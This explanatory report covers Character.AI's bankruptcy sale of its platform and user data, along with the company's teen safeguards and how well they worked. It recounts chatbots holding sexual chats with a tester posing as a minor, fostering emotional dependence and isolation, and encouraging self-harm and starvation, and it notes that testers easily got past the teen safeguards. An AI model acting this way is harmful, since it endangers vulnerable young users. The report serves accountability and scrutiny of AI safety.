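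Disney's licence does not include users' chats. In November the company chose a separate opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. Its owners had registered it in Delaware the day before. The company wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

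The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Florida, Colorado and New York joined the coalition but Texas did not, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026). The platform's records cover more than 21 million US accounts, including about 2.1 million registered to minors. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the records include IP addresses and risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged. The proposed contract did not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests.

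The states cited a line in that policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) quotes. But their case has a weakness because, according to Bot Mutiny, one safeguard they rely on applies only when a company has promised not to transfer its users' data, and Character.AI's policy says the opposite. On 18 November the US Trustee, the government official who oversees bankruptcies, appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman.

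At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer. Adults' accounts and chat histories would move with the platform so that people could keep using them, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not.

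That exclusion only partly addresses the states' main objection. For years, Character.AI accepted whatever birth date a new user entered, so some children's chats are probably in accounts listed as belonging to adults. The states also wanted to protect chats written by minors, even if those users have since turned 18. J.F., who was 17 when his mother sued in 2024, would now count as an adult.

The buyer will also get the company's AI models. Jones argues that deleting children's chats would not remove what a model had learned from them. Jones also argues that the judge should pause the sale until the company shows how it trained its models. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made companies destroy models built with data they had obtained improperly.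 Garcia had asked for the same remedy in 2024. Jones notes that nobody has established whether her son's chats remain in the company's data.

### What remains of the claims

Character Technologies is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which would generally mean that people with older claims against it would have to seek payment from the bankrupt company, not the new owner. The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the early filings of how the company would treat the lawsuits.

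A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but not against other defendants. Google has not filed for bankruptcy, so a family with an unsettled claim could still pursue Google, and would be much more likely to be paid if they won. Government agencies can often keep enforcing consumer protection laws during a bankruptcy, so state cases such as Kentucky's may also be able to continue.

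As of 6 December 2026, neither sale was final. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to consider both on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete its purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform for $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). Duffy reported in October that the company would wind the platform down if it could not complete a sale.

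## What did Character.AI change for teenagers, and how well did it work?

Character.AI spent about a year adding safeguards to teenagers' chats, mostly to control what its bots wrote, before it banned those chats in November 2025. The ban only worked on users the company could identify as under 18.

### The safeguards of 2024 and early 2025

Character.AI first added a crisis pop-up. When the system detects keywords related to suicide or self-harm, it shows the user a message about the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*.

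This kind of pop-up depends on the words a user chooses. Setzer's last exchange, as Duffy quoted it, was about coming home, and a keyword filter would probably have missed it. Plainer statements are easier to catch. CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* reports that Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, told a bot named Hero 55 times that she felt suicidal. She died in November 2023, before the company introduced the pop-up. Her parents' lawsuit was one of the three that families filed in September 2025.

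Also in 2024, the company added clearer disclaimers and a notice that appears after an hour on the app. Users can keep using the app after seeing either one. CNN's test of therapist bots had already shown that a character could contradict the disclaimer above it.

On 12 December 2024, three days after the Texas families sued, Character.AI announced a separate model for users under 18. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) quotes the company's aim of "reducing the likelihood" of sensitive or suggestive content. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* goes further than the company's wording, describing the model as built to prevent romantic interactions.

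Some characters also became unavailable to teenagers. In Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, reporters could not open bots based on real people such as Billie Eilish from accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds, but could from an account registered to an adult. The restriction worked on the accounts they tried, but it relies on users giving their true age.

In late March 2025 the company announced a weekly email for parents showing how long their child had spent on the site and which characters the child talked to most. Duffy reported this a week later. The email might have alerted Setzer's parents to the Daenerys bot, but parents have to know about the app to request the email. Juliana's mother had monitored her daughter's life online, but said of the app to CBS News, "I didn't know it existed".

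### Pressure from the Senate and Common Sense Media

Senators Padilla and Welch wrote to the makers of Character.AI, Chai and Replika on 2 April 2025, worried about users' attachment to chatbots as well as harmful messages. *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025) quotes their letter. The senators argued that agreeable replies, AI-generated selfies and convincing voice calls lead users to trust bots too much and confide in them about self-harm and other subjects the bots are "wholly unqualified to discuss". They put average use at 60 to 90 minutes a day.

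They asked each company for:

- its current and past safety measures, and any research on how well they worked
- the names of its safety leaders, and how it looked after the well-being of its safety staff
- the data behind its models, and how that data affected the chance of users meeting age-inappropriate material.

The request for research mattered because a company can announce a safeguard without showing that it works. Duffy mentioned the letter again at the end of April but did not report any answers.

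By then Common Sense Media had tested Character.AI, Replika and Nomi with Stanford University's Brainstorm lab, which studies technology and mental health. Researchers opened test accounts and tried to draw out harmful replies. A Character.AI bot held a sexual conversation with a tester posing as a 14-year-old. A Replika bot told a tester not to let friends' opinions affect how much the two of them talked. When a tester asked a Nomi bot about having a real boyfriend, it replied that being with someone else would be a betrayal.

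Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) adds that testers easily got around the safeguards Character.AI had built for teenagers. This counts against the teen model announced four months earlier, but Duffy's article does not show whether the testers entered the 14-year-old's age when registering the account or only mentioned it in the chat. If they only mentioned it, the adult model may have produced the replies, and the failure was in age checking.

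Common Sense Media advised against companion apps for anyone under 18, judging that the risks far outweighed any benefit. It argued that the apps are designed to create emotional dependence and that adolescents are especially vulnerable to it. Robbie Torney, a senior staff member, said companions may put agreeing with users ahead of steering them away from harmful decisions. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, called Character.AI's decision to admit teenagers "reckless". The nonprofit also called for more research on long-term effects, which it described as unclear.

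Character.AI's spokesperson conceded its controls were not perfect but said they were improving. The company had declined to complete a disclosure form, saying it asked for too much proprietary information. It also said many teenagers use such platforms in "incredibly positive ways" and hoped the researchers had spoken to some of them. That criticism is fair, because adults looking for failures can show what a bot will do but not what most teenagers experience. Nomi and Replika said their apps were for adults only. Nomi's chief executive supported stronger age checks if they preserved privacy, and Replika did not respond to Duffy.

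Two researchers from ParentsTogether, a nonprofit for families, later spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI bots while posing as children and teenagers. They logged more than 600 instances of harm, or about one every five minutes, CBS News reported. They published the results in September 2025, before the ban. The count suggests that a child could come across harmful material quickly, although the researchers chose the bots and wrote the child's side of each conversation.

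### The ban on open-ended chat

In July 2025 Anand told Duffy he wanted a filter that interfered less with role play. On 29 October his company announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Eadicicco quoted the company as saying it did not take the step "lightly" but thought it right, given the questions people had raised about teenagers and this technology.

The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission was already examining seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). In the statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company also acknowledged concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This was a change of position, because the separate model had addressed what bots wrote, and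 the company now accepted that even a well-filtered conversation might do harm.

The ban took effect in stages. From the announcement, Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day. It planned to lower that limit over the following weeks and end their open-ended chats on 25 November. Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make videos, stories and streams with characters. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that they could also reread their old chats. SiliconANGLE therefore overstated the ban's effect when it reported that about 10% of the app's 20 million users would leave.

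ParentsTogether's *Character AI just became the first major AI chatbot platform* describes the new Stories format, which let teenagers make choose-your-own-adventure tales with AI-generated images and voices. A user who chooses among plot options has less opportunity to confide in a character than one who can type anything. In *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, Anand told BBC News that the storytelling features would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot.

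Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reported that Character.AI combined its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona, an identity-checking service, to decide who was under 18. EMARKETER wrote that the company would judge age by the type of character a user chose. Estimating age avoids asking everyone for identity documents, but mistakes may let teenagers pass as adults or cause adults to lose access.

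*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) gives some idea of how hard it is to estimate a user's age from conversation. The study sent ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity messages typical of children, then asked them to estimate the user's age. When the messages stated an age, birthday or school year, the chatbots were right 93–99% of the time. When the messages contained only hints, such as a favourite cartoon, accuracy was 19% at first and rose to 42% as the conversation went on. None of the five blocked a user it had identified as a child. The study did not test Character.AI and focused mainly on children under 13, and telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old is presumably harder.

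The company also promised to fund an AI Safety Lab, an independent nonprofit that would research the safety of AI entertainment.

### Praise, doubts and a warning

Bergman, who was still suing the company, praised the ban. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), he said he had not seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation. Internet Matters, a British online safety group, welcomed the decision but told the BBC that the company should have built in protections from the start. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up in memory of a 14-year-old who died by suicide, said it had again taken "sustained pressure from the media and politicians" to make a technology company act.

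Garcia called Character.AI's age-verification plan "meaningless" unless the company explained how the checks would work. Her other lawyer, Jain, described the ban as a good first step but told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would protect users' privacy while checking their ages. Jain added that the design features that encourage dependence would remain for adults.

Jain also worried about what would happen to attached teenagers when they suddenly lost their bots. Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at UC Berkeley, supported the ban but shared this concern. She said in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that some children might feel as if their best friend or boyfriend had just died. She asked California's health department to warn parents to watch for signs of distress in the weeks after the cut-off. The department did not tell KQED whether it would.

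Setzer's death explains some of the concern. His mother later thought his despondency after he lost his phone was a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case cannot show that losing the chatbot was the cause, but it is a good reason to prepare teenagers for the change.

Teenagers had just under four weeks between the announcement and the cut-off. Character.AI's spokesperson told KQED that the company had consulted online safety experts, reduced chat time before the cut-off and given teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. Torney thought this was better than stopping overnight but still too fast. He wanted the company to connect distressed teenagers with clinicians and to teach parents how to recognise dependence.

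### What tests found after the cut-off

In early December 2025, CBS's "60 Minutes" found it easy to lie about one's age and reach the adult version of the platform, which still had open-ended chat. When the team told a bot that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked while still expressing distress. The system had recognised a direct statement, which is an improvement on the silence Garcia described, but it did not stop the conversation or bring in another person.

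ParentsTogether attributed the age problem to Character.AI having introduced age verification for existing children's accounts but not for new accounts registered to adults. A new account also has no history from which to estimate an age, so a teenager who lost access could register again with an earlier birth date. The ban was probably most effective against users who had registered with their real age.

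CBS ran its test less than two weeks after the cut-off, and Character.AI may have tightened its checks since. It introduced age assurance in Australia only in early 2026, according to eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. In their answers to questions eSafety sent in October 2025, Character.AI and three other companion services showed no meaningful age checks. Character.AI did better on crisis support than the other three, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, which did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a chat.

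Critics also object to Stories, the replacement for chat. ParentsTogether found Stories in which cartoon characters acted out disturbing scenarios. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that the format shows users under 18 explicit relationships and violence. Neither gives a figure for how common such stories are.

### Kentucky's lawsuit and the chats from 2025

Kentucky Attorney General Coleman sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children can still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date. It cites the "60 Minutes" test in support, so the complaint and the broadcast are not two separate findings.

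The first public version had many passages blacked out. Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In one chat, a bot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and recommended going without food. Another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The state also quotes a March 2025 email in which a user told the company's help centre that a bot had mocked them as a mentally ill child and urged them to end their life.

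These messages became public almost a year after the ban, but Kentucky dates them to 2025. The email came eight months before the cut-off on 25 November. Horwitz gives no months for the other two chats, but most of the year fell before that date. The messages are therefore weak evidence about whether the ban worked. They are better evidence about the earlier safeguards, since the crisis pop-up and the teenagers' model both existed by the start of 2025. However, an adult would not have been using the teenagers' model, and Kentucky alleges that at least some of the users were children but does not give every user's age. Horwitz also notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

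Oberoi (2026), a reporter for the technology site Android Authority, tried to produce similar replies and could not. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* does not give the number of attempts or the age listed on the account. The result is encouraging but limited, because a bot's replies vary from chat to chat. The company had also changed the models it used, so the one Oberoi tested may not have been the one that produced the messages in 2025. The failed attempt does not cast doubt on the transcripts.

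### Where teenagers went, and whether the limits will last

Even a perfectly enforced ban would cover only one company. When the ban was announced, the social media consultant Matt Navarra told the BBC that Character.AI would have to keep teenagers interested or see them move to less safe alternatives. The law firm CMS reports that several small developers set up services for the displaced teenagers and advertised them on social media. It describes such services as cheap to run and generally far less safe, but doesn't say how many teenagers joined them.

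Duffy has cited a Pew Research Center survey of teenagers' chatbot use, released in December 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Pew found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and about three in ten use them daily, according to OPB's *Teens are having disturbing interactions with chatbots* (2025). These figures cover chatbots in general, including those that teenagers use for homework, so they cannot be used to tell whether use of companion chatbots fell.

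Common Sense Media reported in July 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, while eSafety found that 8% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had. Differences in age and country may explain part of the gap, but the two surveys probably also differed in how they distinguished companions from assistants.

Character.AI's own restrictions may not last either. On 14 October 2026, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete. They argued that a buyer could reverse these limits and asked for protections for children in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).
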